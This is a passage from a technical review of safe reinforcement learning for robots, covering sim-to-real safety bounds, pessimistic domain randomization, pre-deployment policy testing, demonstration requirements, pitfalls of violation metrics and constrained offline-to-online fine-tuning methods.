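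The bound also uses the largest error anywhere, including in states the policy never visits. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) prove a version that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator, and adds a term for differences in where episodes start.

Total variation can treat a tiny simulator error as the largest possible one. If a simulator without randomness puts the robot a millimeter from where it really ends up, the simulated and real distributions don't overlap, so the distance is 1 and the bound is 9,900. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its bound on the extra cost is $\gamma L_C/(1-\gamma)$ times the average distance, where $L_C$ is the most that future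 cost can change per unit of distance. With an average error of 1 millimeter and an $L_C$ of 0.05 per millimeter, the extra cost is at most about 5. But at the edge of the ditch, one millimeter can make the difference between no cost and a cost of 100, which makes $L_C$, and therefore the bound, much larger.

### Training on many simulators

The usual remedy is domain randomization. Engineers vary the physical properties they are unsure of, such as mass and friction, and train one policy on all the resulting simulators. The constrained version keeps the average cost over the simulators within a limit. A policy with zero cost in nine simulators and a cost of 50 in the tenth averages 5, so it meets a limit of 5 even though the real robot may resemble the tenth simulator.

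Varying the simulators also can't reveal an error that they all share. In an example from As and colleagues, every simulator underestimates the chance of entering a costly state by the same small amount. The best policy in simulation exactly meets the limit there and exceeds it in reality, however close the simulators are to the real environment. (The excess shrinks along with the error.)

Their method, SPiDR (sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization), penalizes disagreement among the simulators. At each step, $n$ simulators with different physical properties predict the next state, and the training cost becomes

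$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s'_{1,j}, \ldots, s'_{n,j}),$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of simulator $i$'s prediction. If four simulators predict that a braking car will be 10, 12, 12 and 14 centimeters from a puddle, the variance is 2, and the policy learns to avoid situations like this one. In three simulated walking and running tasks, eight simulators were enough to stay within the limit, and even 32 added little training time.

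The safety theorem assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's true error. Nobody can confirm this from simulation alone. But in one driving test, SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit, even though its training simulators left out tire forces that the test environment included. This suggests that disagreement among simulators about known properties can give some warning of missing physics, perhaps because both matter most at high speed.

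SPiDR also met the cost limit on two physical robots, a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 (ten trials). On the Go1, a step has a cost when any joint enters the outermost quarter of its range. Plain domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the hardware. It also earned less reward than SPiDR on the race car, because the car drove faster and often overshot its target.

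RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed the Go1's movement commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all trials. The comparison favors SPiDR because RAMU was trained in a single simulator and might have transferred better with domain randomization.

Two simpler remedies failed on the race car. In simulation, widening the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomization safe. On the real car, a tighter limit during training lowered the cost, but not enough. Even a training limit of zero fell short, partly because the optimizer was too weak to find a policy that met it. A more basic problem is that a tighter limit must leave enough margin for the least predictable states, so it also makes the robot cautious where the simulator is accurate.

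SPiDR's drawback is that the user must choose the penalty weight $\lambda$. SPiDR starts with a weight that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, tests the policy on the real robot, and lowers the weight until the real cost is close to the limit. The first trial is safe only if the starting weight is large enough, and each later trial takes some risk to gain reward. In a cartpole task, a single weight kept the cost within the limit for every range of motor strengths tested, but it reduced the reward somewhat.

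### Testing a policy before it acts

Dejavu, Tangri and Calliess's method, tests each new policy before deployment, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. It needs a safe baseline policy that already operates in the real environment. A new policy trained in simulation replaces the baseline only if data recorded from the baseline provide enough evidence that the new policy is safe.

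Like SaGui's training, the test weights each recorded action by the ratio of its probability under the candidate policy to its probability under the old one. It multiplies these weights over each episode and uses the weighted average cost to estimate the candidate's cost. Dejavu then computes an upper confidence bound that remains valid however often it is checked, and deploys the candidate once this bound is below the cost limit. It divides a fixed error allowance among all present and future tests. In the experiments, the total probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is above the limit, was supposed to be at most 10%, including a 2.5% allowance for an unsafe initial policy.

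These experiments used simulators with altered physics in place of the real environment, with 20 random seeds per task:

| Task | Cost limit | "Real" steps per run | Weight left after capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity (running under a speed limit) | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal (navigating among hazards) | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake (crossing a small grid) | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

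At 60 decisions per second, the rate of SOOPER's race car, nine million steps would take about 42 hours of driving.

The guarantee also assumes that the cumulative weight never exceeds a cap, here $e \approx 2.7$. If this ratio cap held over the whole episode, the candidate's expected cost could be at most 2.7 times the baseline's, and the last column of the table would be exactly 1. On HalfCheetahVelocity, capping removed a fifth of the weight, which biases the estimated cost downward. If that loss were spread evenly over the episode, the test could understate the cost by up to 20, four times the limit. The true error is probably much smaller, because the loss grows over the episode and early steps count most.

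Dejavu nevertheless stayed within its error allowance on all three tasks. It earned more reward than SPiDR, which was also safe, and more than an earlier test of the same kind, which barely improved on its baseline. CPO, which trained directly in the "real" environment, earned the most but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit. SPiDR's training used no real steps, but Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty weight by trying four or five values in three versions of each real environment. They left those trials out of the count of real steps.

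Real data can also help identify the environment a policy is in. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) uses real data to estimate a latent vector that describes the environment, and gives that vector to the policy. Its bound on the deployed policy's cost is $d + L_c\,\epsilon(N)$, where $\epsilon(N)$ is the expected error in the vector after $N$ real samples and $L_c$ is a Lipschitz constant. The extra cost shrinks as the estimate improves, if some latent vector describes the real environment well.

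### A middle stage between simulator and reality

Even if the simulator's physics are perfect, the robot will face rooms and obstacles it did not train on. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) found that agents that performed perfectly in a few training environments could fail dangerously in new ones. Averaging several models and blocking actions that a classifier flagged as dangerous greatly reduced catastrophes in a gridworld, but similar methods made no significant difference in CoinRun, a harder video game. Disagreement among the models still helped predict catastrophes in CoinRun a few steps ahead, which could be enough time to call a human.

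Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, addressed both problems with a staged pipeline for a robot that navigates indoors by camera. They added a "Lab" stage between the simulator and the real building. The Lab is more realistic than the simulator, and safety matters more there. The robot has one policy for the task and a backup policy trained with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. While the robot explores in the Lab, the backup takes over whenever the safety critic's value passes a threshold.

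Before the robot moves to real buildings, a PAC-Bayes bound estimates how well it will do in environments it has not seen. In a standard form of this bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{success in new environments} \ge \text{success in the } N \text{ training environments} - \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far training has moved a distribution over policies from one fixed beforehand. With 1,000 training environments, 90% success in them, a divergence of 10 nats and $\delta = 0.01$, the guaranteed success rate is about 80%. The guarantee weakens as training moves the distribution further.

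Hsu and colleagues obtained performance and safety bounds between 70% and 90% in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* and also tested the robot in 10 real indoor spaces. Even a 90% bound allows failure in one of every ten new environments. The bounds also assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, so they cover unfamiliar rooms but not a systematic difference between Lab and reality.

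### How many demonstrations are enough?

Recorded data from the target robot don't have a simulator's errors, but they may cover too little. SSkP's ratio of reward to violations fell by about half with only a tenth of its demonstrations. Quessy and colleagues found a sharper threshold in three navigation tasks with camera images. Their agent learns a safe set, the region in which it may explore, from demonstrations that reach the goal and others that deliberately violate the constraint.

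With fewer than 125 demonstrations, an agent that had to steer around a block never reached the goal. In a task with a narrow passage between two chambers, the threshold was 50. In a third task, where the agent controlled its acceleration and couldn't observe its speed, none of the dataset sizes tested was enough for reliable learning.

The cause was a feedback loop. An agent with too few demonstrations often fails to reach the goal, and training on those failures shrinks the safe set, which makes the agent more cautious on its next attempts. After 50 updates the safe set had almost disappeared, and the agent stayed at its starting point.

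The proposed remedy, optimistic forgetting, deletes the last 25 episodes from the training data if their return was too low. With it, the block task needed 25 demonstrations instead of 125, and the acceleration task became learnable with 125. But deleting failed episodes may also delete new evidence about hazards. The learning curves show return rather than violations, so we can't tell from them whether optimistic forgetting made exploration more dangerous.

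Quessy and colleagues also compared three ways to collect 200 demonstrations for the block task, half of each kind. In one dataset, a hand-written controller produced them all. In another, a learned policy produced those that reached the goal. In the last, an agent that had practiced four different skills for four million steps produced everything. (This agent was not entirely unsupervised, since it needed a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for hitting the block.)

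The controller's data led to the fastest learning, partly because the learned skills reached the goal but had trouble stopping there. But after 50 episodes of further training, the agent with the most varied data had a larger safe set. Quessy and colleagues conclude that variety makes exploration safer, though they base this on maps of what the agent had learned rather than a count of collisions. More skills might help in harder tasks, but training with 16 or 64 skills took too long even in this simple one.

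### What the recordings can leave out

A dataset that lacks safe alternatives leaves the agent with nothing good to imitate. If the recorded arm always passes a post on the left, and something blocks the left side in the new task, the agent may freeze or choose the least bad of several unsafe actions. Rare alternatives cause a milder form of this problem. If the operator braked in only 1% of the recordings of a dangerous state, a policy with a ratio cap of 10 can brake there at most 10% of the time. The agent needs examples of how to escape dangerous states, so more recordings of accidents would not help.

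When unsafe examples are missing, the agent is more likely to be overconfident than stuck, because it has no evidence of where the danger begins. This is why SAFER needs labeled accidents. Even 300 independent lifts without an accident show only that the operator's accident rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 lifts without an accident.

Wrong labels can make an agent too cautious or too reckless. Suppose 500 of 100,000 recorded steps are unsafe and the labels are wrong at random 1% of the time. About 5 unsafe steps are then labeled safe and about 995 safe steps are labeled unsafe, so about two thirds of the steps labeled unsafe are actually safe. An agent trained on these labels would tend to avoid useful actions that are safe.

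Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. If the contact sensor misses light scrapes, every light scrape is labeled "safe", and training on reward will make scraping common if scraping is faster. More data from the same sensor would contain the same error.

A random check could easily miss this mislabeling. If an engineer inspects 300 random steps labeled "safe" and finds no mistakes, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all the "safe" labels are wrong. But the 500 unsafe steps make up only 0.5% of the data, so all of them could still be labeled "safe". It would be better to inspect steps where the arm was close to the wall.

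## Measuring violations avoided and performance lost

Comparing methods takes at least two numbers, one for harm and one for performance, because a robot can avoid harm by never moving and can often earn the most reward by ignoring the cost signal. Each of the usual measures leaves something out, and sometimes this changes which method looks better.

### What the common measures leave out

The most direct measure of harm is the number of violations during training. This number depends on how long training lasts and how much the agent attempts, so a policy like CPQ's motionless ant would score very well. Counting violations only until the policy reaches a set level of performance avoids this problem, but a method that never reaches that level has no score.

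Final cost divided by the cost limit measures only the finished policy, not the cost incurred during training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a running robot whose average cost was 180.5 a fifth of the way through training and 15.4 at the end, under the limit of 20. *FOSP* also reports the average cost over all of training, which it calls cost regret, and this measure would reveal such a period of high cost.

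Other measures combine harm and performance in a ratio. The SSkP experiments divide reward by violations, and the Recovery RL experiments divide successes by violations. With invented numbers for two policies:

| Policy | Reward | Violations | Reward per violation | The same, with 1,000 added to each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| Fast | 900 | 60 | 15 | 32 |

The fast policy has the better ratio even though it has six times as many violations. The ranking is also arbitrary, as the last column shows. Adding a constant bonus to the reward at every step doesn't change which behavior is best when episodes have a fixed length, but here it reverses the ranking.

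Averaging the ratio of reward to violations over training runs can also mislead. Suppose one method earns a reward of 100 in each of two runs, with 1 violation in the first run and 100 in the second. Its average ratio is 50.5. A second method that earns the same reward with 4 violations in each run has an average ratio of 25, although it caused 8 violations in total and the first method caused 101.

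Chen and colleagues plot the highest reward so far against the cumulative cost so far. This shows both quantities, but the highest reward may come from an unsafe policy. In their BallRun task, an agent learning from scratch earned a reward of 1,056 early on at nearly four times the cost limit, then settled at 315 within the limit. Such a plot would still show 1,056 as the agent's highest reward.

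Yang and colleagues define two measures of a guide's benefit, adapted from earlier work on transfer learning. The safety jump-start is how much closer to the cost limit the guided agent is in its first episodes than an agent that learns from scratch. If the limit is 25 and the two agents start at 40 and 80, the jump-start is 40. If the guided agent instead starts below the limit, the jump-start is 55, whether its cost is 24 or 2. The other measure, the difference in time to safety, is how many fewer interactions the guided agent needs to become safe. On this measure, an agent that is slightly over the limit for 100,000 steps counts the same as one that is far over it for just as long. The measure also has no finite value when the unguided agent never becomes safe, as happened with SAC-Lagrangian in SaGui's hardest environment.

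Both measures depend on the agent that learns from scratch, so the same guide looks better next to a worse learner.

### What 60 clean episodes show

If an episode contains a violation with probability $p$, then 60 independent episodes are all free of violations with probability $(1-p)^{60}$. That probability is 5% when $p$ is about 4.9%. So after 60 episodes without a violation, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one episode in 20 contains one.

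The real uncertainty is often larger. The 60 test episodes behind each entry in Keswani and colleagues' comparison came from only three trained policies, and a flaw in a policy can affect all of its tests. If a method produces an unsafe policy in one of every three training runs, three runs would all produce safe policies 30% of the time, and testing those three policies for longer would not reveal the problem. Even if all three policies are perfectly safe, the 95% upper limit on the share of training runs that produce unsafe policies is 63%.

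### Accidents in the controlled setting

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) distinguishes the goal of reducing total learning time, including time spent on source tasks, from the goal of reducing only the time spent on the target task. Violations can likewise be counted across source and target tasks or only on the target task.

Yang and colleagues defend leaving the guide's training out of their evaluation partly on the ground that its share per task shrinks as more tasks reuse the guide. This argument is about training effort, but one can write a similar total for harm per target task:

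$$V_{\text{target}} + \frac{w\,V_{\text{source}}}{K},$$

where $V_{\text{target}}$ and $V_{\text{source}}$ are the numbers of violations in the two settings, $K$ is the number of target tasks that share the guide, and $w$ is how bad a source violation is compared with a target one.

In a simulator, $w$ is zero, so the guide's crashes don't count. In a laboratory with a real robot, $w$ may be close to one. If the guide causes 50,000 violations in training and saves each student 2,000, it prevents more violations than it causes only after 25 tasks. Learning from recorded accidents that had already happened adds no harm, but staging new collisions to give SAFER its unsafe examples does.

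Trials in the target task that engineers use to choose settings belong in $V_{\text{target}}$, although researchers often leave them out.

### Three reasons for lower reward

The right standard for lost performance is the best policy that meets the same cost limit. Comparing with an unconstrained policy would attribute to the prior the loss of reward that no safe policy could earn. The guide's reward is too low a standard, since SRATRL's student earned much more than its teacher.

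A learner with a safe prior can fall short of this standard for at least three reasons. Its skills may not be able to produce the best policy, for example if every recorded lift stops at 10 centimeters and the new box is 15 centimeters deep. The guide's data may not cover what the student needs, perhaps because the guide never drove into the half of the building where the goal is. Or the student may inherit critics so pessimistic about unfamiliar actions that it avoids them even when they are safe and useful.

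The remedies differ, so it helps to know which reason applies. One could find out in a simulated copy of the target task, where extra violations do no harm. First, train a reference policy there without the prior, for as long as it takes to become both safe and good. Then make three separate changes to the disappointing learner:

| Cause | Search for skills that reproduce the reference | Re-estimate the critics from the old data | Add the reference's trajectories to the data |
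|---|---|---|---|
| Skills can't produce the policy | Fails | Little change | Little change |
| Data are missing | Succeeds | Little change | Improves |
| Inherited values are wrong | Succeeds | Improves | May improve slowly |

Re-estimating the critics adds no information about the environment, so if it helps, the old data were good enough and the values were wrong. New data can also correct wrong values over time, so an improvement from adding data alone doesn't show that the old data were inadequate. If the last two changes help only when made together, both causes are present. The cost limit and the rule for adjusting the Lagrange multiplier should stay the same throughout, because a badly set multiplier can also lower reward.

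No study seems to have run the whole test, but several have made one of these changes or a similar one. The closest evidence on missing data comes from SaGui, where a student that learned only from its guide's actions never found a policy that was both safe and good.

### Adding corrections to fixed skills

In *Residual Skill Policies*, Rana, Xu and colleagues (2022) built four tasks that the recorded behavior could not solve. Their ten-step skills came from hand-written controllers that pushed or grasped a block on an empty table. The new tasks had a slippery table, a tray with raised edges, a stack to build, or an object the arm could reach only with a hook. In the stacking task, the arm had to place a block on a larger one, but the controllers never raised the gripper that high.

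Their method, ReSkill, freezes the skill decoder and adds the output of a second policy to each decoded action:

$$a_t = a'_t + \delta a_t.$$

Here $a'_t$ is the decoded action and $\delta a_t$ the correction, which depends on the state, the skill and $a'_t$. An untrained correction is random and would spoil useful skills, so ReSkill multiplies it by a weight that rises from about 5% to 95% over the first 20,000 steps.

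Across five random seeds per task, ReSkill reached higher final performance than SPiRL, PARROT and a version of itself without corrections. The skills still helped with exploration. In the first 20,000 steps, the arm moved an object on 45% of steps when it sampled from the skill prior, 9% when it chose skills at random, and under 1% when it took ordinary random actions.

This is good evidence that fixed skills can limit performance, though the corrections may also help because the correcting policy learns from every step, while the policy that chooses skills gets feedback only once every ten steps. Testing both versions on a task that the skills already solve would show how much the more frequent feedback helps.

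PARROT did poorly on the slippery table and with the hook for a slightly different reason. Rana and colleagues attribute this to its constrained action space, but its invertible flow didn't rule out any actions. The agent probably didn't find the actions it needed because they were too unlikely, and longer exploration might have helped.

Rana and colleagues did not measure safety. Their corrections give the agent back the full range of actions, including any that the decoder had ruled out. If each correction can move the gripper by 2 millimeters, ten of them can move it by 20, so the gripper can hit a wall that the skill alone would have cleared by 15 millimeters. A risk predictor like SSkP's, which scores only the skill, would have to score the corrected actions to catch this. A smaller limit on the corrections would also reduce the danger, but the arm might then be unable to lift the block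 high enough.

### Why a cautious policy is hard to improve

Chen and colleagues tested Marvel, their method for fine-tuning policies trained with CPQ, on ten DSRL tasks. They used SAC-Lagrangian as the online learner, with five random seeds and a cost limit of 20. The table shows average reward and cost for six of the ten tasks. Every column except the first shows results from the end of online training.

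| Task | Offline policy | Ordinary fine-tuning | From scratch | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11.0 | 177 / 18.5 | 242 / 10.9 | 604 / 19.8 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14.0 | 142 / 24.1 | 115 / 12.7 | 341 / 19.5 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3.0 | 132 / 23.0 | 315 / 5.6 | 307 / 5.5 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72.0 | 391 / 16.9 | 294 / 7.2 | 548 / 18.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17.0 | 974 / 15.4 | 1,074 / 28.8 | 1,545 / 20.0 |
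| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |

On four of the six tasks, ordinary fine-tuning ended with less reward than the offline policy it started from. On CarRun and AntCircle, this was partly because the offline policy was over the cost limit, but on CarCircle and BallRun, fine-tuning both lost reward and exceeded the limit. Marvel stayed within the limit on all six tasks and earned the most reward on four of them. Learning from scratch earned slightly more reward on BallRun, and PEX, which chooses between an old and a new policy, earned more on AntCircle.

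Chen and colleagues compared the inherited critics' rankings of states and actions with the policy's actual returns. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. For recorded BallCircle actions, the reward critic's correlation was −0.39, so it tended to rank worse actions higher. Marvel's re-estimation step, which drops CPQ's penalties, raised the correlation to 0.83. For randomly chosen actions, the step raised it from −0.24 to 0.57 on BallCircle, but only to about zero on CarRun.

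Their theorem explains why re-estimation works better on familiar actions. After $K$ rounds, the inherited error is $\gamma^K$ times its original size, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ about 460 rounds reduce it to 1%. The remaining error grows with $\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is the most the policy can favor any state-action pair relative to the data. More rounds do not reduce this error because it comes from missing data.

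Most of the gain on BallCircle came from re-estimating the reward critic. Re-estimating only that critic gave a final reward of 365 at a cost of 11.2, while re-estimating only the cost critic gave a reward of 64. Re-estimating both gave 511, and Marvel's full version, which also raises the estimates where the policy is uncertain, gave 604. But on CarRun, re-estimating only the reward critic pushed the cost far above the limit.

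Marvel's other component deals with the Lagrange multiplier. On BallCircle, BEAR-Lagrangian ended offline training with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65. Marvel's controller ignores the offline value and responds to three quantities:

$$\lambda = \max(0,\; K_p\,e + I + K_d\,D),$$

where $e$ is the present cost minus the limit, $I$ is a running total of past excess, $D$ is the recent rise in cost, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are adjustable gains. Suppose the cost has risen from 5 to 18 under a limit of 20. Then $e = -2$ and $D = 13$, and with both gains at 0.05 and no past excess, $\lambda$ is 0.55. An ordinary multiplier that started at zero would still be there. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticizes penalties that start only after the average cost has exceeded the limit, and replaces the sudden switch with a smooth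 response.

Marvel's re-estimated critics make the agent explore more, and the cost can jump at the start of fine-tuning until the controller brings it down. Violations were much worse with an ordinary multiplier starting at zero. Even when fine-tuning goes well, Marvel gains some of its extra reward by using up the cost allowance. On BallCircle, the average cost rose from 11.0 to 19.8, which leaves almost no margin.

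### Starting with new critics

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, go further and train no critic offline. The policy learns by imitation, and a new critic gets a short warm-up on the recordings before online training starts. They tested this with four algorithms on eight groups of simulated manipulation tasks. On a puzzle task, one algorithm's success rate rose from under 40% to about 70%. The method also clearly helped on a task with three cubes, but results on most other tasks were about the same.

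This is weaker evidence about inherited values than it seems, because the change also affects the starting policy, which usually learns partly from the offline critic but here learns only by imitation. Also, when Chen and colleagues replaced the inherited critics with new ones trained on the recordings, training on BallCircle ended with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51. They suggest that their re-estimation phase was too short to learn good values from scratch.

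Li and colleagues did not measure safety either. Starting with a new reward critic may only slow training, but a new safety critic's estimates of danger are uninformative until it has been trained. Replacing the reward critic and keeping the old safety critic would be more cautious, though the CarRun result shows that this can fail too.

*RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the offline policy as a guide and trains a separate student with new critics. At each step, it subtracts the episode's cost so far from the limit to get the remaining budget. It executes the guide's action if that action's predicted future cost fits within the budget and is at most slightly higher than the student's. Otherwise it executes the student's action if that fits, and if neither fits, the one with the lower predicted cost. It phases out the guide over the first 40% of training.

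SOOPER's test is similar, but it predicts the cost of continuing with a safe policy. Yu and colleagues predict the cost of continuing with the student, which is unreliable at first. Their bound reflects this. It allows the combined policy to exceed the limit by as much as the student would alone, plus

$$(\zeta + 2\varepsilon)\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\,\frac{H-t}{H+1},$$

where $\zeta$ is the extra predicted cost allowed for the guide's action, $\varepsilon$ is the largest prediction error and $H$ is the number of steps for which the guide may act. With their initial settings ($\zeta = 1$, $H = 75$ and no discounting), this is 37.5 even if the predictions are perfect. The cost limit is 30.

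In four simulated tasks with two robot hands, RBGA kept the cost near the limit and earned more reward than directly fine-tuning the offline policy and critics. Without the budget test, the cost took longer to fall to the limit and the reward was no higher. These results come from three random seeds. The budget test can't start until its cost predictor has had some training. Under the published settings, the hands take about 1.3 million steps, or at least 17,000 episodes, before the test starts. That is fine in a simulator but would be far too many unprotected attempts on real hands. Yu and colleagues ran a policy on a real arm and hand, but they trained it entirely in simulation.

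*FOSP* fine-tuned a policy on a real robot arm. At each step, it chooses at random between the actions of the old and new policies, favoring the one with the better balance of predicted reward and cost. On five simulated navigation tasks, fine-tuning raised the average reward from 11.1 to 16.2 and lowered the average cost from 7.6 to 0.5. The real arm had to reach targets among unfamiliar obstacles, with 20 attempts at each of three tasks. It collided in 32 of 60 attempts before fine-tuning and 14 of 60 afterwards.

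But it also collided in 25 of the 60 attempts recorded during fine-tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that starting from an offline policy is "not a loophole around safety", because the usual safety requirements apply as soon as the policy begins collecting new data.
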